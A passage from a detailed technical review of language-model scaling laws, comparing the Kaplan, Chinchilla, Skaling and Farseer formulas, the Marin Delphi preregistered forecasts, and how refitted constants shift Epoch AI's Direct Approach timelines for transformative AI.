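| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Shorter warmup and tuned settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

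The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues published two figures. They measured 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for their large batch size (the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates).

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as the embedding table, and in Kaplan and colleagues' models the two shared weights. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but the last layer multiplies by its whole matrix for every token. In the smallest model of Porian and colleagues, it holds 4.8 of the 5.2 million parameters, so leaving it out makes the compute estimate about 16 times too low. In the largest model the error is 8%. On a logarithmic plot of best model size against compute, the omission moves the small models down and to the left along a line of slope 1, which makes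 a trend with a slope of one half look steeper.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Small models at small budgets do best with about that many tokens or fewer, so warmup lasted their whole run. At these budgets, a tiny model trained for longer looked better than it should have, which made the best model size seem to grow quickly as the budget increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter, which lowered the exponent for this growth by about 0.1.

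Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues on the earlier paper's use of one learning-rate decay schedule for every model. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run lowered the loss considerably, including at larger budgets, but lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Pearce and Song also found little effect on the exponent in tiny models, where it was 0.49 both with separate decay schedules for several run lengths and with a constant learning rate chosen for each model. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but mostly wrong about its effect on the best split.

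The remaining 0.1 came from tuning. With Kaplan and colleagues' fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models took only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues searched for good settings on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated with power laws, in which batch size grew roughly as N^(2/3) and the learning rate shrank as N^(−1/3). They also had to change the setting that determines how many steps the optimizer averages past gradients over, because small batches make the gradients noisier.

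On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer accounts for 0.13 of the 0.34 drop in the exponent, and warmup and tuning for about 0.1 each. The shares depend partly on the order of the corrections. Pearce and Song attribute more to the embeddings because they set out to explain an exponent of 0.73, which already includes the batch-size correction, and because embeddings make up most of the parameters in models as small as theirs. They did not examine warmup. Neither team could check its account against the original losses because those are not public. *Practical Scaling Laws* uses 238 of Porian and colleagues' runs instead.

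Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, though they estimate that the effect is small. Their extrapolation to 77 billion parameters is a bigger weakness because it spans a 23,000-fold increase in compute. The estimate's 95% interval is 70 to 86 billion, but also counting the compute of the attention operation raises the estimate to 94 billion.

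Developers now often fit separate laws for these settings. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tuned models of 50 to 400 million parameters and found that the best learning rate falls as N^−0.31 and the best batch size grows as N^0.80. At five billion parameters, its law gives a batch size of about 2,750, compared with roughly 2,000 from Porian and colleagues' law. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses sweeps on the smaller models of a scaling ladder to set the learning rate and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) for the larger ones. Each such law is another extrapolation, and its errors affect the losses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its learning-rate law depends strongly on the text used to measure the loss and on the formula chosen.

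### What the robustness tests can detect

Schaeffer and colleagues' tests support the claim that plausible errors in the parameter counts barely affect the fit, which is narrower than their conclusion that developers can still rely on the 2022 guidance. Every refit used the same five-constant formula and the losses that Epoch AI reconstructed from the 2022 plot. If those losses were wrong, or if the formula had the wrong shape, as several later studies argue, all the refits would have the same flaw and still give similar results.

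The team's derivations also change N while holding D fixed, but Epoch AI calculated D from N, so a real miscount would distort both. If the error is uniform, this makes little difference to the conclusion, because B can offset the error in D just as A offsets the error in N.

The losses are the more worrying input, because the study did not test distorted versions of them. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and similar settings from earlier work and rules of thumb. If these settings suited large models better than small ones, the small models' losses would be too high, and the fit would attribute the excess to model size. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nat at the smallest compute budgets. The benefit had mostly disappeared by about 10^19 FLOP, and DeepMind's isoFLOP experiments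 started at 6 × 10^18, so poor tuning probably did much less harm there.

A change in training method can also affect all sizes alike. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) tried fitting the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimizer, but the data could not determine the constants reliably. It therefore uses one set of constants for all optimizers and gives each optimizer two multipliers, one for N and one for D. These multipliers act like changes in A and B, so a better optimizer can change the optimal ratio of D to N by a constant factor, but not how that ratio varies with compute. The multipliers can't represent the effect of a badly chosen batch size that hurts mainly small models.

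Porian and colleagues' final experiment is better evidence for the 2022 allocation than the distortion tests, because it uses neither the 2022 data nor the loss formula. They trained new models on different text and found the best size at each budget by interpolation. The optimum was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter across the whole range of budgets on RefinedWeb, and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. However, the results provide little information about E, A or B, and the largest model had under a billion parameters.

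The near-constant ratio of training text to model size may also depend on how researchers set up the network. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained two- and four-layer models with maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a model gets wider. The best model size then grew as C^0.42 and the best amount of text as C^0.58, where C is training compute, so the ratio would rise by about 45% with each tenfold increase in compute. The study calls this evidence preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for large models.

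The counting problem arises in another form in newer recursive models, which pass the text through the same layers several times and so use more parameters per token than they store. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) measures its ratios in tokens per stored parameter but calculates compute from the number of parameters in use, counting shared layers once for each pass. Two of its models can use the same compute per token and train on the same text, yet have different ratios because one stores a separate copy of the layers for each pass. A rule of 20 tokens per stored parameter would therefore give these two models different amounts of training text.

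## Whether the formula has the right shape

Careful counting and tuning can't fix a formula that has the wrong shape. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for data to a term for model size, so it assumes that extra text lowers the loss of small and large models equally. Three teams tested this on grids of real runs and found that larger models gain more. They disagree about what should replace the formula, and the replacement matters much less for DeepMind's own runs than for newer ones.

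### Fitting one variable at a time

The simplest test holds model size fixed. For a single value of N, the formula becomes

L = E_N + B/D^β, with E_N = E + A/N^α.

If the formula is right, separate fits for each model size should give a falling E_N but the same B and β every time.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted a separate curve of loss against training tokens for each model size, using the 240 runs that Epoch AI reconstructed from the 2022 plot. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41 after two extreme values were dropped. Too few runs shared the same number of tokens to fit loss against model size in the same way. The separate curves had a mean squared error of 7.76 × 10^−5, against 4.77 × 10^−4 for the five-constant formula, or typical errors of about 0.009 and 0.022 nats.

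The comparison favours the separate curves because they use three constants for every model size. Their typical error is about the same size as the uncertainty in Epoch AI's readings of loss from the colour scale, so the curves may be fitting reading errors. With only a handful of runs per model size, different combinations of floor and exponent can fit the data about equally well, so some of the spread in the exponent is probably noise.

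The team then trained a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D without the formula, using 80% of the runs, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Over 20 random splits, its average squared error was almost half that of the formula. A kernel regression, which predicts each loss from those of similar runs, did about as well. On one of the team's own sets of small models, the formula was 30 to 40 times worse than either method. The team therefore advises replacing the formula with standard regression methods.

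Their network has roughly 264,000 weights and was trained on about 190 runs. It did well on the test runs because they were withheld at random and so lie among the runs it was trained on, but nothing constrains its predictions outside the range of that data. The team found the best allocation by evaluating the network on a grid inside that range, taking the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitting power laws to the results. Any extrapolation therefore still depends on power laws. The team also had to trim the ends of the compute range by hand, and the fitted constants were sensitive to the range they kept.

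The recommended allocation hardly changed. The network gave exponents of 0.482 for model size and 0.504 for tokens, while the formula gave 0.513 and 0.487. The two exponents for model size differ by less than two of Epoch AI's standard errors.

### Do larger models gain more from extra text?

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran a sharper test with about 1,000 models trained at sizes and token counts spaced by a factor of √2. For each model size, they subtracted the loss at √2·D tokens from the loss at D tokens. This removes E and the whole parameter term, so under the Chinchilla formula the difference should depend only on D, but it also varied systematically with N. Doubts about how to count parameters don't affect this test, because both runs in each pair use the same model.

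Videau and colleagues measured this interaction on 404 of these runs. They fitted a small curved surface to the neighbours of each run and used it to estimate how much an extra parameter or token would lower the loss. An extra parameter lowered the loss about 35% more with ten times as much text, and an extra token lowered it about 17% more with ten times as many parameters. Diminishing returns are far stronger, since an extra parameter lowers the loss only about a twentieth as much in a model ten times as large. This makes the interaction easy to miss in the middle of a grid.

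An additive fit uses the same average benefit from text for every model size, which is too large for small models and too small for large ones. Its errors therefore grow where model size and data are badly out of proportion, and they have opposite signs at neighbouring corners of the grid of model sizes and data amounts.

Poor tuning could produce a false interaction, and Videau and colleagues warn that training recipes can shift it. The best check is *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), a study for a European project that builds open language models. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count, and found the same pattern of errors.

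### The rival equations

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula already linked model size and data:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

It has four constants: N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D. Because the outer exponent applies to the sum, the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. The formula has no floor above zero on the loss. α_D governs both the outer exponent and the data term, so a fit can't adjust them separately.

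Videau and colleagues combine this idea with the Chinchilla formula in what they call the Skaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If k is below 1, the same drop in the sum inside the brackets lowers the loss more when the sum is small, so extra text helps a large model more than a small one. Adding an interaction term to the Chinchilla formula would be simpler, but the term would need a negative coefficient to match the data. The formula would then predict that a large enough model trained on little text gets worse as it grows. Ajroldi and colleagues rejected that option for this reason.

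The same equation gives the optimal N and D with or without the extra exponent, because raising a positive sum to a positive power doesn't move its minimum. But the exponent changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β, which changes the recommended split.

Li and colleagues go further with their Farseer law, in which the floor, the data prefactor and the data exponent all depend on model size:

L = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁))

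This formula has nine constants. The table shows the data term calculated from their fitted values, with losses in bits per character, as in the paper. Under the Chinchilla formula, every row would be the same.

| Parameters | Data exponent | Data term at 100 billion tokens | Gain from doubling the text to 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.46 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 1 billion | 0.31 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
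| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.111 | 0.013 |

The coupled form produces nearly the same trend with one extra constant. For a small model, the parameter term dominates the sum, and the loss falls with the amount of training text at an exponent close to β. For a very large model, the exponent is close to kβ. On the same grid, Videau and colleagues' constants give exponents of 0.39 and 0.16.

Neither rival formula gives a believable floor on that grid. In the Farseer law, both the first term and the data exponent shrink to zero as the model grows. An infinitely large model would then have a loss of about 0.002 bits per character, however little text it was trained on. The coupled form's floor is 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the additive formula. Videau and colleagues don't take the near-zero value literally, because k and E trade off against each other and no run is large enough to separate them. On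 their own grid, the floor falls from 1.75 to 1.14 nats when they let k vary. Whether E can be interpreted as the entropy of text therefore depends on the formula as well as the data.

### Errors on runs outside the fit

Videau and colleagues fitted all three laws with the same optimizer and tested them on larger models or more text than the fits had included. The table gives the average percentage error in the loss. SK-Grid is their own set of 134 runs.

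| Training runs | Larger models: Chinchilla | Larger models: Skaling | Larger models: Farseer | More text: Chinchilla | More text: Skaling | More text: Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid | 1.48 | 0.47 | 2.37 | 1.98 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| SK-Grid | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| Farseer grid, code only | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 3.74 |
| DeepMind's runs, reconstructed | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.12 |

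On the first two grids, the coupled form cuts the error by a factor of two to three, but on DeepMind's 2022 runs it barely improves on the additive form. There it is slightly worse for larger models, slightly better for more text, and nearly tied within the range of the fit, with an error of 0.61% against 0.63%. The fitted k is 0.77 on DeepMind's runs, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 on the first two grids, so DeepMind's data are much closer to additive.

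Differences in tuning may explain part of this, as Videau and colleagues suggest. A small improvement is also hard to detect because the reconstructed losses are imprecise. In addition, the fit by Videau and colleagues included the five outliers that Epoch AI left out.

Ajroldi and colleagues independently tested the coupled form. They fitted it and the additive formula to models of up to 983 million parameters, then predicted the losses of their 1.7-billion-parameter models. The root-mean-square error was 0.0174 for the additive formula and 0.0056 for the coupled one, with k again about 0.41. The predicted models are less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit, and the team cautions that nobody knows whether such laws hold far beyond the fitted range.

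For forecasters, the most relevant test keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and scales up compute. Videau and colleagues split the Farseer grid into 14 such ratios and held out the eight runs that used the most compute at each. The Chinchilla formula's average error was 2.34%, against 0.60% for the coupled form. Its error was highest, at 3.47%, between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, a range that includes the ratio of 20 for which the formula is best known.

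When fitted to SK-Grid, the additive formula predicts a loss of 2.46 nats for a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and the coupled formula predicts 2.43. At Chinchilla's size and training length, which require about 600 times the compute of the grid's largest run, the predictions are 1.97 and 1.77. That gap is nearly as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the published constants. The evidence for that grid favours the lower prediction, since on three further runs at around 10^22 FLOP, the additive formula's average error was 5.17% and the coupled formula's was 0.70%.

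### How much of the error comes from the shape?

Some of the additive formula's error comes from how its floor, E, is fitted. Videau and colleagues removed E from the fit by comparing pairs of runs in which one had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. Subtracting the two losses cancels E, so they could estimate the other constants first and calculate E afterwards. This reduced the additive formula's error on the largest runs of the Farseer grid from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the coupled form's 2.3%. On SK-Grid, the error fell only from 5.17% to 3.67%, still far above the coupled form's.

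The Farseer law's accuracy depends heavily on who fits it. Li and colleagues tested it on six runs outside their grid, including a 25-billion-parameter model, and reported an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. (They call this a 433% reduction, but the reduction is 81%; the Chinchilla error is 433% larger.) Videau and colleagues couldn't reproduce the advantage. On seven such runs, their fit of the Farseer law had an error of 2.43%, and the Chinchilla formula's was 2.46%. They also tried Li and colleagues' original fitting procedure, which gave no significant improvement in most tests.

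*Practical Scaling Laws* supports Li and colleagues. When the team withheld the tenth of the Farseer grid that took the most compute, the Farseer law had a root-mean-square error of about 0.7%, against 2.2% for the Chinchilla formula. The team fitted the Farseer law from 200 random starts and the other laws from 30, because the Farseer law's nested exponentials create more local minima. Competent teams can get such different results when fitting this nine-constant law that it is a risky basis for a forecast, even if its best fit is excellent.

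### The bend in the 2022 frontier

The Chinchilla formula implies that the best model size follows a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grows, but DeepMind's results bent slightly towards smaller models at large budgets. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, the team fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the envelope of their training curves. The three lines gave different projections, and the team left the question to future work.

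If the bend is real, no fixed values of α and β can reproduce it. The coupled form can't either, because its best model size also follows a straight line. A data exponent that falls as models grow, as in the Farseer law, can produce a bend. So can poor tuning, such as the overlong warmup that Porian and colleagues corrected. The warmup's effect fades as compute increases, so it would flatten the frontier the way DeepMind saw.

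Later work hasn't settled whether the best number of tokens per parameter rises or falls with compute. Li and colleagues find that it rises steadily, and they note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow this trend. But developers also choose high ratios to make models cheaper to run, so the match is weak evidence about training efficiency.

Videau and colleagues analysed the same grid and found the opposite, with the ratio falling roughly as C^−0.15. They located the best split from smooth surfaces through the measured losses, without assuming a scaling law. On their own grid, the coupled form makes the ratio rise slowly. Ajroldi and colleagues' fitted constants imply a rise of nearly 50% for every tenfold increase in compute.

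The difference becomes large at the scale of current models. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the optimum is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive formula fitted to the Farseer grid, but 20 to 40 under the coupled form and the direct estimates. That budget is about 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fitted grid, too far for any of these curves to be reliable.

### Where the formula breaks down entirely

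The authors of *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu, identify three faults that no choice of constants can fix.

The predicted loss goes to infinity as the number of training tokens goes to zero. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token in Chinchilla's vocabulary equal probability has a loss of only 10.4 nats. With Epoch AI's constants, the formula predicts a loss above that for a one-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than about 3.8 million tokens. The shortest reconstructed run used 245 million tokens, so this fault has little practical effect on language models.

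The formula also can't represent overfitting, since the loss it predicts always falls as the model grows. In Bryant and Liu's experiments with images of handwritten digits, the best network for 60,000 training images had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse.

The formula has no separate variable for the amount of training, so it can't distinguish a run that reads 100 billion tokens once from one that reads 10 billion tokens ten times. Compute isn't an independent variable either, since N and D determine it through C ≈ 6ND.

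Bryant and Liu's alternative uses T for the total number of tokens processed and D for the distinct ones:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

Here L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly at random. The last term in h represents overfitting, and the fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The equation has eight fitted constants. If every token is new, the overfitting term is negligible, and h is small, the equation reduces to the Chinchilla formula with A = (L₀ − E)a and B = (L₀ − E)b.

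If the additive formula gives a reducible loss of r, the fraction lowers it by about r²/(L₀ − E). With Epoch AI's floor, the reduction is 0.005 nat when r is 0.2 and 0.12 nat when r is 1. It is negligible for a large model but substantial for the experiments that use the least compute, which help determine the constants.

On the tenth of DeepMind's reconstructed runs that used the most compute, the extended law had a root-mean-square error of about 0.8%, against 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. This gain looks much bigger than the coupled form's on the same data, though the two studies held out different runs. It seems to come from a more flexible data curve and from the fraction, which, like a k below 1, makes text more valuable to larger models. It probably doesn't come from modelling overfitting, because the fitted "overfitting" term barely depends on model size (γ = 0.013) and so acts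 as a second power law in the amount of text.

The extended law has a clearer advantage for runs that repeat their text, because the Chinchilla formula doesn't account for repetition. On a public set of such runs, with those using the most distinct text withheld from fitting, the extended law's error was 4.6%, compared with 10.9% for the Chinchilla formula.

### The case for keeping it

Within the range of its data, the Chinchilla formula is about as accurate as the measurements, so a more complex formula could improve the fit only slightly. Its average error on DeepMind's runs is 0.63%, or about 0.016 nat at a loss of 2.5, which is slightly less than the variation between random seeds.

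The formula's five constants are also easier to interpret than the alternatives. Each term has one cause, and the best split of compute between model size and data follows from a few lines of algebra. The researchers who recommend the neural network concede that it isn't interpretable, but they object that the formula has no theoretical basis. That objection is fair for transformers, though Lin and colleagues derived an additive law of this form for linear models trained in a single pass.

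Extra constants can also make it harder to estimate the floor, the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. When Bryant and Liu fitted their law to DeepMind's runs, it predicted the withheld runs well but barely constrained the floor, which it estimated at 1.46 nats with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.88.

A team with its own scaling ladder can fit the six-constant coupled form and look at k instead of choosing a formula in advance. A value near 1 means that the additive formula is adequate for those runs, and a value near 0.4 means that it will probably overestimate the loss of much larger models. Someone who has only DeepMind's published runs gains little from using the coupled form, because it predicts them about as well as the original does.

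## Forecasting larger training runs from the fitted constants

DeepMind's largest isoFLOP runs used 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 33,000 times as much, so forecasting it from the 2022 data is a very long extrapolation. At that scale, the choice of constants changes the recommended model size by more than a factor of two. It also changes the predicted loss by more than the total reducible loss predicted by the refit.

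### A run of 10^26 FLOP

The calculation has the same steps as for Gopher's budget, where the refit favoured a model nearly twice as large as the unrounded 2022 constants did. With the refit, G is 0.120 and the allocation exponent is 0.5126, so

N_opt = 0.120 × (1.67 × 10^25)^0.5126 ≈ 1.0 trillion parameters

D_opt = (1.67 × 10^25) / (1.02 × 10^12) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

The table repeats this for all four sets of constants. The last column shows how much of the budget each split would waste if the refit is right.

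| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Predicted loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded | 0.33 trillion | 50 trillion | 153 | 0.109 | 1.799 | 35% |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.42 trillion | 39 trillion | 93 | 0.101 | 1.795 | 23% |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0% |
| Refit with the five outliers kept | 2.3 trillion | 7 trillion | 3 | 0.044 | 1.93 | 21% |

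Wasting 23% of this budget would cost about $32 million, assuming the same chip speed and hourly price used to estimate Meta's excess for Llama 3 at $3.4 million.

*Chinchilla Scaling* gives a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, based on an 80% interval. At exactly 10^26, a ratio of 40 means 0.65 trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens, and a ratio of 4 means 2.0 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. The unrounded 2022 constants imply a ratio well outside this range. A developer who trained at one end of the range when the optimum was at the other would waste about 37% of the compute, more than the 23% wasted by following the old constants if the refit is right. Epoch AI's correction therefore rules out the 2022 parametric advice at this scale but doesn't give a precise replacement. Keeping the five outliers puts the optimum just below the range.

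The predicted losses differ by 0.085 nat, all of it due to the refit's floor, which is 0.124 nat higher and outweighs its smaller reducible loss. The unrounded constants predict 1.795 nats for this run, which no amount of compute could reach under the refit because its floor is 1.817. The refit predicts 1.880 nats, a loss that would take only 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the budget, under the unrounded constants. One run of this size on DeepMind's text and tokenizer could settle which prediction is right, because the gap is about four times the variation between random seeds.

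The two sets of constants also give different forecasts of when text becomes scarce. Epoch AI's scenario for a world without new text assumes a stock of 300 trillion tokens. That stock runs out at 4 × 10^27 FLOP under the unrounded constants and at 4 × 10^28 FLOP under the refit. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the difference is about a year and a half.

### The Delphi forecast

The best recent test of such extrapolations comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models in public. Its Delphi suite (2026) consists of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, before training it on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss.

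The project fixed one training recipe for every size:

- The architecture is that of Qwen3, with the Llama 3 tokenizer and its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.
- The text is a mixture of filtered web pages (Nemotron-CC), computer code (StarCoderData) and mathematics (ProofPile 2).
- The optimizer is AdamH, a version of the standard Adam that holds the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value. Weight decay then has nothing to do, which removes one setting that would need tuning at every scale.
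- The learning rate rises over the first 10% of training, stays constant, and falls to zero over the last 20%. A transfer rule sets its peak for each model, lowering it as the number of tokens T grows, in proportion to T^−0.3.

The card does not print the law's formula. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reproduced Delphi's procedure for forecasting benchmark scores, and there the compute law is a floor plus a single power law in compute:

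L(C) = E + K·C^−γ

The forecast of the loss probably had the same form. The Chinchilla formula also takes this form along its compute-optimal path, with γ = αβ/(α+β). This form has three constants instead of five, but it describes only models whose size and training data are well proportioned, and it can't be used to choose how to split compute between parameters and training tokens.

Delphi's largest run has 24 tokens per parameter. At 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's refit gives an optimum of 19, and the unrounded 2022 constants give 51. Marin chose Delphi's proportions from its own experiments on different text, so the run's closeness to 19 is independent but loose support for the refit's allocation.

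The factor of 300 compares the final run with the largest run in the fit. The 81 fitted runs cover seven compute budgets. If they are spread evenly, about a dozen are at the top budget, and these alone total about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. All 81 runs together therefore used at least 4% as much compute as the run they were used to predict, which is still a small amount for knowing the result in advance.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

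At a loss of 2 nats, a 0.2% error is about 0.004 nat. The equivalent change in compute depends on the slope of the loss curve, which flattens as runs grow. The table takes that slope from Epoch AI's refit. It gives the factor by which a run could have used less compute and still reached the forecast loss, if the forecast was too high by the amount shown.

| Forecast too high by | Factor in compute at 10^23 FLOP | Factor in compute at 10^26 FLOP |
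|---|---|---|
| 0.004 nat | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.018 nat | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 nat | 3.2 | 27 |
| 0.1 nat | 8.5 | 210 |

This partly reconciles Delphi's success with the 14-fold to 146-fold disagreements in compute that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among near-equal fits. Delphi was one of their four ladders, and they extrapolated it over the same distance. At 10^23 FLOP, those disagreements correspond to differences in loss of only 0.08 to 0.13 nat on the refit's curve.

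But Delphi's error was about twenty times smaller than even the narrower of those gaps, so flatness alone can't account for it. Some of it was probably luck. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts on all seven of Delphi's held-out runs, three each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and one at 10^23, using the average loss over Paloma, a standard collection of test texts:

| Forecasting method | Average error on the seven held-out runs (nats) |
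|---|---|
| Pretrained network correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.009 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.018 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 smaller runs | 0.149 |

The Delphi team's average error of 0.018 nat is about four times what 0.2% implies for the largest run. It is still good, equivalent to a factor of 1.6 in compute at that scale. The pretrained network did better on average, but its error grew from 0.005 nat at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 nat at 10^23 FLOP.

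The five-constant formula did badly on the same data. Its error of 0.149 nat at 10^23 FLOP corresponds to at least a 19-fold error in compute, which is about what one would expect when different sets of constants fit almost equally well. Delphi's result therefore supports using one recipe at every scale and fitting a simple law to the best models. It gives little reason to trust a forecast from a general five-constant fit, even one made carefully on clean data.

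*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted a power law to the 221 reconstructed DeepMind runs with up to four billion parameters, then predicted losses for the 24 runs of larger models, with an average error of 1.34%. A quadratic surface in the logarithms of model size and data had an error of 0.79%. Both errors are larger than Delphi's, even though the largest model predicted was only about four times the size of the largest in the fit.

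Marin has since repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. The difference is still a forecasting error, even though it favors the developers. Because the team registered its prediction, outsiders can measure the error whether the final loss is above or below the forecast.

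### From loss to benchmark scores

Few people care about the loss itself, and a small error in it can become a large error in a test score. To forecast benchmark accuracy, Delphi first predicts from compute how many bits per byte a model will need to compress the worked solutions to a test, then converts that figure into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, on which Delphi's largest model scores 25.9%. When they fitted both steps to the small models only, the forecast was essentially zero, because those models all score near zero and show too little variation to fit the curve. They then anchored the curve with stronger models from other developers, as Delphi does. The curve fitted well, but the forecasts were still poor when enough of the larger models were left out of the fit. The largest model sits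 near the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in bits per byte became large errors in accuracy. A developer training a model beyond every public one would have no stronger models with which to anchor the curve.

Their own alternative fits accuracy on easier versions of the test, where the model gets help. In the most accurate version, a second model that can see the solution influences each token. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, this version's forecast came within three percentage points of the largest model's score.

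### Timelines built on the reducible loss

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, uses the formula to forecast when AI will transform the economy. The method estimates how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's scientific writing from a person's, and counts the model as able to do scientific work if that amount exceeds the length of a scientific paper.

An ideal judge reading human text gets evidence from each token that a person wrote it rather than the model. If E is the true entropy of text, the average evidence per token, in nats, is exactly the reducible loss R. A judge who starts undecided needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to be 90% sure, which takes roughly 2.2/R tokens. At 10^26 FLOP, this is 35 tokens with the refit and 22 with the unrounded 2022 constants.

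People are worse than ideal judges, so Epoch multiplies the result by a slowdown factor, whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 6.6 and 433. With a factor of 50 and a paper of 10,000 tokens, for example, the model needs a reducible loss of 2.2 × 50/10,000 = 0.011 nat. Under the refit, this takes 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with 1.7 × 10^32 under the unrounded constants. The refit requires a hundred times less compute because its loss starts closer to its floor and approaches it faster. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute under the refit and 88 times under the unrounded constants.

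Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, measured the effect in Epoch's own code in May 2024. The published Direct Approach used the 2022 constants. Swapping in the refit gave:

| Output of Epoch's code | 2022 constants | Refit | Refit with outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 | 2040 |
| Median compute required (FLOP) | 10^36 | 10^34 | 10^33 |
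| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% | 69% |

The shifts between the forecast years are more informative than the years themselves, which depend on other assumptions. With different assumptions, Epoch's interactive version gave a median of 2033 from the 2022 constants. Five data points at the edge of DeepMind's experiment move the median by four years.

The forecast depends above all on E, the loss floor. Suppose a 10^26 FLOP run reached exactly the 1.880 nats that the refit predicts, but the true floor were one standard error (0.03 nat) higher than the refit's. The compute needed to reach a reducible loss of 0.011 would then fall by a factor of 38. If β were one standard error higher instead, and the reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP were unchanged, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.3. These figures are not error bars, because the constants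 change together in a real refit.

That is a weak foundation because, at 10^34 FLOP, the refit's reducible loss is 0.002 nat, a tenth of the variation between random seeds and less than a tenth of the standard error of E. The estimate of E also depends on the choice of formula, as the fits by Videau and colleagues showed. Under the refit, a run of that size would also need about 130 quadrillion tokens, more than 400 times the 300 trillion in Epoch's scenario for scarce text. Convergence Analysis lists data among its open questions about the method.

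Other inputs move the date at least as much. When Convergence Analysis made the text over which a model must pass for human ten times longer, the median in the interactive model went from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's assumptions about spending and technical progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

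The tournament's spending forecasts were too low. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, with annual growth of 6% to 11% after that. Nesov estimates that training a leading 2026 model takes roughly 10^27 FLOP, which costs on the order of a billion dollars.

Epoch describes the Direct Approach as a theoretical framework and advises against relying on its headline dates. It treats the compute figure as an upper bound because AI could transform research without imitating scientific papers perfectly.

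### Other data and tokenizers

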